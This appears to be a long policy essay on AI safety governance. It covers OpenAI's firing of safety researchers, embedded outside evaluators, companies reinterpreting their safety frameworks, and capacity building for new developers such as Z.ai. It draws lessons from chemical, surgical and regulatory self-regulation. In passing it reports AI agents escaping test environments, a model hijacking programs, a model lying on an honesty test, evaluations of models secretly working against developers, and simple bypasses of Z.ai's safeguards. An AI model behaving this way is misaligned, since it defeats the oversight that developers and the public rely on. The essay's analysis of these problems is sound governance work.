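In October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says in The Indian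 Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees who work with evaluators need written rules on what they may share, and someone independent of their managers should review the evidence before the company fires one of them. Without these protections, even a justified dismissal may make other employees afraid to raise concerns.

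### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators embedded in a company can support its safety staff without depending on it for their careers. In a pilot from July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each embedded one researcher at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this.

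OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The pilot may therefore have been much more useful to OpenAI's safety staff than to outsiders trying to judge the company.

On November 16, OpenAI announced longer assessments by four organizations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the arrangements, and Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares them with what Altman had promised:

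| Evaluator | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
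| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | A report mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material but can't demand that it remove a finding just because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how any removals affect its conclusions. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

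But in September, Altman had promised access like an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of an evaluator's team and choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI says it must balance access with security and confidentiality, and that this is only a first phase. Secrecy is a reasonable concern, since an evaluator could take valuable knowledge to a rival. But it doesn't explain why a company should choose whom an evaluator interviews if the evaluator has already agreed to keep secrets.

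Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which is a more serious gap for a weak safety team. An evaluator studying a model's behavior may never learn that the safety team asked for more time and the executives refused. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including how it divides its computing power and makes safety decisions. The auditors would also interview staff and could give the board an uncensored report.

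Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Fear of losing a client may make an evaluator as reluctant to object as an employee who is afraid of being fired.

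In October, Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says six people can't audit a leading AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack supports his concern. According to Mother Jones, the investigators had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

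### When the people at the top oppose the measure

Internal authority does little good if the chief executive, the staff or the investors can take it back. OpenAI's board controlled the company through a nonprofit and had the legal power to fire Altman, which it used in November 2023. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, publicly expressed regret within days. Altman returned, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board.

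The board reportedly dismissed Altman because it thought he had misled it, so the episode wasn't a dispute over a particular safety measure. But it is still strong evidence of the limits of formal power. If a board can't keep a chief executive from returning after it dismisses him, a head of safety probably can't sustain a long delay that the chief executive and most of the staff oppose.

Investors can also undo a reform before anyone uses it. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the New Yorker on Dario Amodei's time at OpenAI. Amodei wanted to preserve OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. Altman agreed, but Amodei then found a clause in a deal with Microsoft that would let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this.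 In late 2024, new investors put in $6.6 billion on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional business, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

Safety frameworks have often given way to product releases too. The Midas Project collected four cases and asked or quoted the companies about them:

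| Company | Its promise | What it did | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Not to release a model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on a test of honesty | Released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent a week later | The limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding |
| Google | To evaluate the risks of any update that brings a material increase in performance | Released an update that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro | Earlier evaluations covered the update, and additional ones had found it safe |
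| OpenAI | To add safeguards against misaligned behavior once a model reached a "High" cybersecurity rating | Released GPT-5.3-Codex with measures that might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule was meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods |
| Anthropic | To pause if it lacked adequate safeguards | Dropped the promise | It couldn't make such a promise alone while rivals raced ahead |

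xAI's reply is weak, because a coding model that acts by itself may have more opportunity to do harm than a chatbot. OpenAI's interpretation would make its rule hard to trigger, since the company says it has no robust way to test whether a model can work alone for long periods. Google's reply might be adequate if its additional evaluations were thorough. But a week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation, and The Midas Project suspects that the earlier update had already run on the new model.

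None of the four cases shows executives overruling their safety staff, who may have agreed with the decisions. But in each case, the company that wanted to release or develop a model also decided what its own rule required. Even a safety team with strong power to delay releases couldn't have used it if executives could decide that it didn't cover a coding model or an update. Anthropic's case is different because the company gave competition as its reason. A more powerful safety chief would have faced the same competitors and might have made the same choice.

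### Making a reform harder to reverse

A reform lasts longer if people outside the company have to agree to its removal, or at least find out about it:

| Where the reform is written | Who can undo it |
|---|---|
| An internal budget or job description | Executives, possibly in secret |
| A published safety framework under California's SB 53 | The company, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
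| An agreement with a state's attorney general | The company, at the risk of a dispute with the state |
| A court order | A court |
| A law | The legislature |

Reformers who can't get a new law passed can still use SB 53. If a developer's published framework gives the safety chief the right to delay releases, ignoring that right could violate the law, although the fines are small. The framework should also say which releases and updates the right covers, and let someone outside management settle disputes about the wording.

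OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware gives its board some of the outside support it lacked in 2023. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the agreement left the nonprofit's board in charge of the business. The agreement makes it harder to take over the board's role, but it can't make the directors use their power, and they still decide how to weigh safety against other interests.

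California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack, which he blames on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that it has strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

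These are allegations. The two explanations call for different remedies. If Bonta is right about the culture, a court could order the company to give its safety staff more authority, and Altman couldn't cancel the order. If the main problem is that nobody yet knows how to control such agents reliably, a stronger safety team could still have insisted on better isolation for the tests, but it couldn't have made the agents safe.

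Auditors also need outside backing. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want an independent body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Midas Project adds that audits do little good if companies write the standards. It points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules under a federal regulator's oversight.

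Employees may be the quickest source of support, since OpenAI's staff brought Altman back within days. Far fewer have rallied behind safety so far. Before OpenAI fired her, Wang guessed that the people who had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement made up 8 to 10 percent of employees at the leading AI companies. Signing a public statement is much easier than threatening to quit, so even fewer would probably defend a safety chief against a popular chief executive. Reformers should therefore win over engineers and product managers before asking for new formal powers. Involving those employees in setting a goal, as Karnofsky recommends, would give more of them a reason to defend it.

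## Capacity building for new developers

Capacity building is for a developer that wants a safety measure but lacks the skills or tools to use it. Such a developer needs five things, in this order:

| Need | Help that exists | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A person responsible | Job descriptions in framework templates | Give someone the authority to hold back a release |
| A list of risks to test for | Framework templates | Add the risks of its own product |
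| Working tests | Free testing software | Choose the right tests and interpret the results |
| Safeguards it can install | Free guard models, technical reports | Fit them to its model and keep them up to date |
| Someone to check the result | Government institutes and nonprofit testers | Give them access and fix what they find |

The order matters because each step depends on the ones before it. If nobody is responsible, nobody has to act on a bad result. Without a list of risks, the staff don't know what to test for, and without tests they can't tell which safeguards the model needs.

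### From a responsible person to an outside check

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) borrows from risk management in other industries. It calls the person responsible for a particular risk the "risk owner" and has the board oversee how senior managers handle risk. At a company of 30 people, one employee might own every risk, but someone else should check that employee's work. An outside adviser can coach the risk owner but can't hold back a release.

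A new developer can start its list of risks from a template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is in the public domain, so any company can copy it. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory have published a framework with a similar list. It defines "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

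Both lists concentrate on catastrophes, so a company that copied only those risks could still repeat Grok's failure with sexualized images. METR's template includes a step for adding other risks. It also leaves blanks for decisions that only the developer can make, such as when to test during training and why. METR says it doesn't believe the template's text is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A newcomer could publish the template under its name in a day, but it would be complying only on paper.

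Testing takes more skill. In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models and recording the results. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a companion collection now offers more than 200 ready-made tests. The playbook covers everything else a testing team needs, including a safe place to run untrusted code and a way to audit requests to models. The institute says almost every serious testing team has had to build these things from scratch. Advice on containing agents during tests is especially useful after the summer of 2026, when agents broke out of test environments at companies much richer than new developers.

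Some tests are illegal however skilled the staff are. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that US law forbids prompting a model for child sexual abuse material, even to check that it refuses. Some developers test related but legal concepts instead, and others avoid such testing. Law enforcement agencies are allowed to run the real test, but they may lack the money or expertise. A new developer with this problem needs an authorized partner, because more staff training won't help.

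The safeguards a developer can install depend on how it releases its model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add a guard model, which screens requests and answers. Some, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are free to download. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't rely on a guard model because users can leave it out. Tse and colleagues still think guard models help prevent accidental misuse and give other companies a starting point for their own safeguards.

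Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defenses for models with published weights. A developer has to do this before training, so help that arrives a month before release is too late. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, publishes technical reports that can help a newcomer plan. One from July 2025 classifies ways to limit biological misuse, and Tse and colleagues drew on it when they arranged safeguards by stage of development.

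Finally, someone outside the company should check the result. METR's template gives outside evaluators access to the developer's most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. Some governments also test models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025, the Chinese research institute CAICT published an evaluation of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk. CAICT doesn't name the model in most of the results it reports. Anonymity may encourage developers to take part, but it also means customers can't avoid a model that did badly.

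### The cost of missing standards

Free tools save a developer less work if they don't work together. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) came out of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024 with more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. The paper reports that a lack of standards makes safety methods slower and therefore more expensive to add. Several groups build tools for the same job, and these tools often don't work with one another.

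The problem is worst for people building on open models. A company that pays to use a closed model usually gets some content filters with it, but one that downloads an open model has to find, connect and maintain its own. François and colleagues also found weak defenses against attacks on AI agents and few tests for languages other than English, so a new developer in Indonesia could install every available safety tool and still not know how their model behaves in Indonesian.

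These findings come from practitioners' experience, and nobody measured the extra cost. Mozilla and Columbia had already campaigned for open models, so they had a reason to prefer better tools to limits on release. The findings are still plausible, and they show how hard it can be to tell inexperience from cost. Connecting five incompatible tools is an expense for a large company, and a start-up may have nobody who can do it, so a common standard would help both.

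### Whether help has changed what developers do

There is no good public evidence that help alone has led a new developer to adopt a safety measure. The clearest change came at a testing organization, Apollo Research, which dropped its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect. Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. But this account comes from the AI Security Institute, which makes Inspect, and Apollo was already an expert tester.

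Shanghai AI Laboratory's experience is more relevant. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them. In July 2025, the laboratory published its framework with Concordia, along with results from the first tests it ran under that framework. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) credits Concordia with running the biological and chemical tests.

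The laboratory updated that report in February 2026, adding tests that included 17 harder cyberattack scenarios. This time, the researchers thanked Concordia only for its earlier work. The laboratory may have learned to run all the tests itself, which is the goal of capacity building. But it might also have hired its own specialists without Concordia's help. It is also a state-backed research institute, so it has less reason than a start-up to hurry a product to market.

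Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, changed its practice more abruptly. It released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, said it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

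Two months later, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tried the model first. Z.ai also said it had added filters for risky requests, monitoring, and training to refuse malicious tasks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

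Concordia had co-hosted a workshop on open-weight models in Shanghai in July, and in November it and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues. Concordia's advice may have influenced the delay, but there are other good explanations. One is that GLM-5.3 was more dangerous than GLM-5.2. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 fully hijacked a program in 4 of 100 tasks in Anthropic's tests, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in none. Z.ai may also have been reacting to criticism of GLM-5.2, or to reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models.

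Other Chinese developers were also changing their safety practices. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyberattacks at Kimi. Shared factors, such as more capable models or more attention from regulators, may explain more of these changes than the help any one company received.

Z.ai's new safeguards were also weak. Anthropic's researchers got around them with fairly simple techniques and weakened the model's refusals by altering its weights. Anthropic is a rival that wants to slow Chinese developers down, so its criticism deserves some caution. But Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, agree that existing safeguards for open-weight models typically fail when someone modifies the model.

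### Combining help with duties

Help is more likely to work if it comes with a date by which the developer has to do the work itself. A duty that begins before a developer can meet it encourages paper compliance, but a developer that gets help with no duty attached has little reason to stop being a beginner. An invented schedule shows how a government could combine them:

| Months after the developer qualifies | Duty that begins | Help that ends |
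|---|---|---|
| 3 | Name a person responsible and publish a list of risks | A free adviser |
| 6 | Test every model before release | An engineer on loan to set up the software |
| 9 | Install safeguards against the dangers the tests find | Free help with fitting guard models |
| 12 | Pay for an outside check, with fines for failing to do so | A free first assessment |

Free help needs an end date only if each additional developer adds to its cost. Inspect and METR's template can stay free, because one more user costs their makers almost nothing. End dates on other help also give companies less reason to feign inexperience, since they would gain at most a few months of free help.

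The EU AI Act is an example of a phased duty, since its rules for the most capable models took effect in August 2025, a year before the fines. METR updated its template in August and November 2025 and marked which passages came from the EU's code of practice. Developers therefore had free wording to work from for most of the year without fines.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The duties behind the deadlines probably influenced these large companies more than the free templates did, since the companies could easily have written frameworks without help. Closing most of the remaining gaps also requires decisions that a company must make itself, with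 or without a template.

A law can also spare newcomers by setting a threshold. A threshold based on revenue or staff numbers is easy to measure, but it can miss a small company that releases a dangerous model. The EU's strictest rules instead depend on whether the model poses "systemic risk". Many newcomers start from an open model. According to Tse and colleagues, under the EU's code a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties once its changes significantly alter the model's capabilities or risk.

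METR's template requires strong protection against theft only if a developer's model is at least as capable as some model that anyone can already download. A thief would gain little by stealing a weaker one. As open models improve, newcomers can build more capable models before they have to pay for this protection. A similar capability threshold could limit the grace period in the invented schedule, so that a newcomer whose first model matched the industry's best would have to meet every duty before releasing it.

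### Whether help speeds up a newcomer

One objection is that capacity building creates another competitor. Free help saves a newcomer money and staff time, which it can spend making its models more capable. It may also make the company look responsible to customers and investors before it has done much. Z.ai, for example, was planning a $4 billion share sale in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*, and a company raising that much money gains from a good reputation.

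Supporters of capacity building can reply that helpers can limit themselves to testing and safeguards. An engineer who installs a guard model doesn't have to give advice on training. For tools that are already public, François and colleagues cite the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which says most security experts think open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who often get such tools anyway. Refusing to help a new developer install Inspect, which anyone can download, would hardly slow the developer down.

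The reply is weaker for testing than for safeguards, because a developer that learns where its model does badly can train it to do better, and Inspect's ready-made tests include coding and reasoning. Helpers can reduce this problem by concentrating on tests of dangerous abilities and of whether the model refuses harmful requests. They can also run the most sensitive tests themselves and give the developer the results without the questions.

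An organization that helps a new developer build safeguards can publish what it did and which tests the model failed, which makes it harder for the developer to look responsible without doing the work. It should also refuse to let the developer advertise the partnership until an outsider has checked the safeguards. A willing developer may dislike these terms but has good reason to accept them if it can't build the safeguards alone. A developer that wants the partnership announced but won't allow the check probably cares more about its reputation than about the safeguards.

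### When inexperience was not the cause

If a developer has the tools and trained staff but still doesn't use a safety measure, inexperience is probably not the reason. To check this, the helper should ask the staff to use the measure once on an older model. They may fail because the trained people have left, the tool doesn't work in the product's main language, or the test would be illegal. The developer then still needs help, though perhaps of a different kind. If the staff succeed but the developer releases its next model without the measure, more training won't change that.

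A lack of skill may explain why Z.ai didn't protect GLM-5.2 better. But the company added several layers of protection to its next model within two months. Few companies could learn to build such safeguards from nothing in that time, so Z.ai could probably have done more for GLM-5.2. It is at least as plausible that Z.ai didn't believe such safeguards would make its models safer. Its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in a memo that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers. Still, the weaknesses Anthropic found in GLM-5.3 suggest that Z.ai may also have lacked some skills.

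An offer of help can be useful even if the developer turns it down, particularly when the developer's reasons for leaving safety measures unused are in dispute, as xAI's are. The offer should name one measure and one upcoming release. If the staff show they can use the measure but the release goes ahead without it, the helper should stop the training and find out who decided against the measure and why.

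## What goes wrong when the cause is misread

Training a developer to use a safety measure it doesn't want mostly wastes the trainer's time. Other mismatched remedies do more damage because they make the real cause harder to find, either by making a careless developer look careful or by pushing an honest one to hide its problems.

### Promises that cost nothing to break

If a developer skips a safety measure because it benefits from doing so, a promise to use the measure doesn't change that incentive. The developer can sign the promise, do the parts it would have done anyway, and ignore the rest.

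In 2023 and 2024, 16 technology companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

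The answers to single questions suggest what the companies found easy:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every danger on the White House's list | 2 of 16 |
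| Give its trust and safety team resources or authority | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

A company that sells a model has to tell customers what it can do, so the first promise required nothing new. The second was almost as easy, since all 16 companies got credit for belonging to the same government consortium. The highest average for a whole commitment, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, but companies without models that generate them got full credit automatically. The eight with such models averaged 84 percent.

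Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, and its company scores fit the lower figure. Some companies may protect their models well but keep the details secret from thieves. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the low average of 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because companies have to publicize a reward for it to attract reports.

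Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they disclosed, but only one of the eight commitments required disclosure. The study also didn't test why companies fell short. Some of the low scores are probably due to vague wording and to signatories that hardly develop models. The results are consistent with a lack of incentives, but they can't show that it was the cause.

The chemical industry provides stronger evidence, because American factories have to report their toxic emissions regardless of any voluntary commitments. In 1989, after the Bhopal disaster had badly damaged the industry's reputation, its American trade association created a program called Responsible Care and made all its members join. The program listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Members graded their own progress every year. One of the association's board members called the approach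 a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of its size and type. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. In the simplest analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. Their study is therefore better evidence that the program failed to help than that it did harm.

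King and Lenox describe how such a program can become a "smoke screen". When good and bad companies display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, and the companies with the most to hide benefit most. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so someone who looked only at that total would have thought the program was working.

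Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, argue that King and Lenox's second analysis depended on the few plants that joined or left the program. Their own working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the program's effect from differences between firms that join and firms that don't, they used conditions at a firm's other plants to predict whether the firm was a member. Members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, their toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to nonmembers' plants.

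Adding an outside audit may not solve the problem. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. One possible reason is that an auditor can confirm that a company follows the listed practices without learning whether it pollutes less. The White House Accord runs the same risk because its first deadlines also concern procedures.

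Self-regulation seems to have worked better in the American nuclear industry, where a government regulator backed it. King and Lenox report that the industry's own safety body twice showed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which inspected the plants itself and ordered one to shut down. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not fully explain the difference.

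The first sign of an empty promise is a progress report that lists meetings, policies and appointments but no results. Another is that the companies with the worst records sign quickly and ask for few changes to the text.

### A mandate without the skills to follow it

A legal duty can make an organization report that it uses a safety measure long before its staff can use it well. A well-known example involves the World Health Organization's checklist for surgical teams. In a 2009 study of hospitals that introduced the 19-item list, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and the complication rate from 11 to 7 percent. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist.

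Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals during three-month periods before and after each hospital introduced its checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

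The checklists may still have reduced deaths. The odds of death after the change were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95 percent interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of up to a fifth. If the measured drop was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But the interval rules out anything close to the 2009 result, in which deaths nearly halved.

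By 2013, almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 percent of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarizes the doubts of Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard. If he was right, much of Ontario's reported compliance existed only on paper.

Reformers often contrast Ontario with a program in Michigan that aimed to prevent infections from central venous catheters, which are tubes placed in a large vein. It included a checklist, but *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* describes much more. Each intensive care unit formed a team with a senior manager, a physician, a nurse and an infection specialist, and the team leaders got training, regular coaching and statewide meetings. *Human Factors Engineering Contributions to Infection Prevention and Control* adds that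 units stocked carts with the necessary supplies and let staff stop a colleague who skipped a step. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* sets the two side by side:

| | Ontario | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Surgery of many kinds | Use of central venous catheters |
| Participants | 101 hospitals, under a government policy | 103 intensive care units that accepted an invitation |
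| Period after the change | Months 3 to 6 | Up to 18 months |
| Main result | Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent | Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use |

The comparison is only suggestive, because the two programs differ in many ways. Infections from one device are easier to prevent than deaths from all surgery. Michigan's units volunteered, so they may have been more eager to improve, and they had longer to learn. Neither program had a randomized comparison group. *Explaining Matching Michigan* notes that the original design couldn't prove that the program caused the drop, although a later randomized trial elsewhere found that hospitals using it did better than the general trend.

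It is unclear how much training came with Ontario's surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues report that 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special intervention or educational program, but *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* cites critics who say that hospitals only handed out educational material. Both could be true, since a leaflet might count as an educational program.

A closer comparison is a Spanish project to reduce catheter infections. It began with checklists alone, and infections did not fall until it adopted the full program, according to *Human Factors Engineering Contributions*. Scotland introduced the surgical checklist as part of a national safety program, and *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6 percent relative fall in deaths there. That study was also observational, but surgical deaths fell faster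 after the program began, with no such improvement among other patients.

Together, these cases make it plausible that a mandate achieves little when staff haven't learned to use the measure. In AI development, the early sign would be that nearly all new developers say they ran the required tests, but none ever fixes or delays a model as a result. An inspector who sees this should ask to watch a test.

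### Fines for companies that mean well

Punishment suits a company that breaks rules for profit. In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described what happens when inspectors treat every company as if it were one. When an inspector enforces a rule literally where it makes little sense, managers who had been trying to run a safe plant pay for a change that makes nobody safer. They conclude that the inspector cares more about the rule than about safety, so they begin to do only what the rules require, contest each citation, and stop telling inspectors about problems. Kagan and John Scholz later divided rule-breakers into three types, partly to avoid this mistake.

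Bardach and Kagan relied on case studies and interviews, so their book is better evidence of how resentment develops than of how often it does. Karnofsky expects something similar at AI companies. He thinks people who have to carry out a safety measure they find unreasonable may work hard to meet its wording and lose interest in its purpose. He works for a company that such rules would bind, but the reaction will be familiar to engineers who have had to fill in pointless forms.

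Fines do the most damage when the regulator depends on companies to report their own failures. Suppose a regulator fines a developer $1 million for each incident it reports and $3 million for each one it hides, but finds only a tenth of the hidden ones. Hiding an incident then costs $300,000 on average, less than a third of the cost of reporting it. The fine for hiding would have to exceed $10 million before reporting became cheaper. It is simpler to waive the fine for incidents that a company promptly reports and fixes, and save the punishment for concealment.

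The first sign of trouble is usually that a company voluntarily reports fewer minor problems. A company whose models do more work each month should normally find more small failures. If its reports nearly stop and its lawyers start answering questions that engineers used to answer, the fines may be discouraging it from disclosing problems.

If a regulator is lenient with a company that deliberately left out a safeguard to save money, the company learns that a good excuse will let it keep doing so. The regulator can tell such a company from one that made an honest mistake by what it does after a warning, since an honest company has every reason to fix the mistake before the next inspection.

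### Targets that nobody can reach

A binding target can speed up work that people know how to do, but if nobody knows how, it puts pressure on the people who decide whether the target applies. Karnofsky says this happened at Anthropic before the company replaced its safety framework in February 2026.

The next level of the old framework implied that models should be protected from theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build it in that time without something close to a long pause.

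Preparing for the previous level had been urgent and focused, but the target for this level left staff to either gamble on approaches that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement didn't apply soon. The target also made Karnofsky feel pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds and that the safeguards were on track. He thought that declaring a threshold crossed would bring little public benefit.

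Such pressure makes even an honest reassurance less informative. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the assessors never raise a false alarm. If they miss 10 percent of crossings, a report of "not crossed" leaves a 9 percent chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If pressure raises the miss rate to 60 percent, the same report leaves a 38 percent chance.

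Karnofsky's solution was to separate the assessment from the target. Anthropic now publishes reports that describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and a list of goals that its staff consider ambitious but achievable. This should make it easier for the company to be candid, but it also frees the company from the consequence that critics valued most.

A reformer should be suspicious when a company redefines a threshold just as its models approach it, or when each reassuring report needs a longer argument than the last, though either may reflect honest learning. Asking the engineers privately whether they have a plan for meeting the target helps. If they don't, a stricter deadline will probably lead the company to stretch its assessment to make it look as if the target has been met.

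### More evidence for people who already agree

Trying to persuade decision-makers who already accept the danger wastes time, even though a good study rarely makes anyone less careful. In Gan's racing scenario, a six-month study would take up a third of the 18-month takeoff period, and these decision-makers would keep racing throughout the study.

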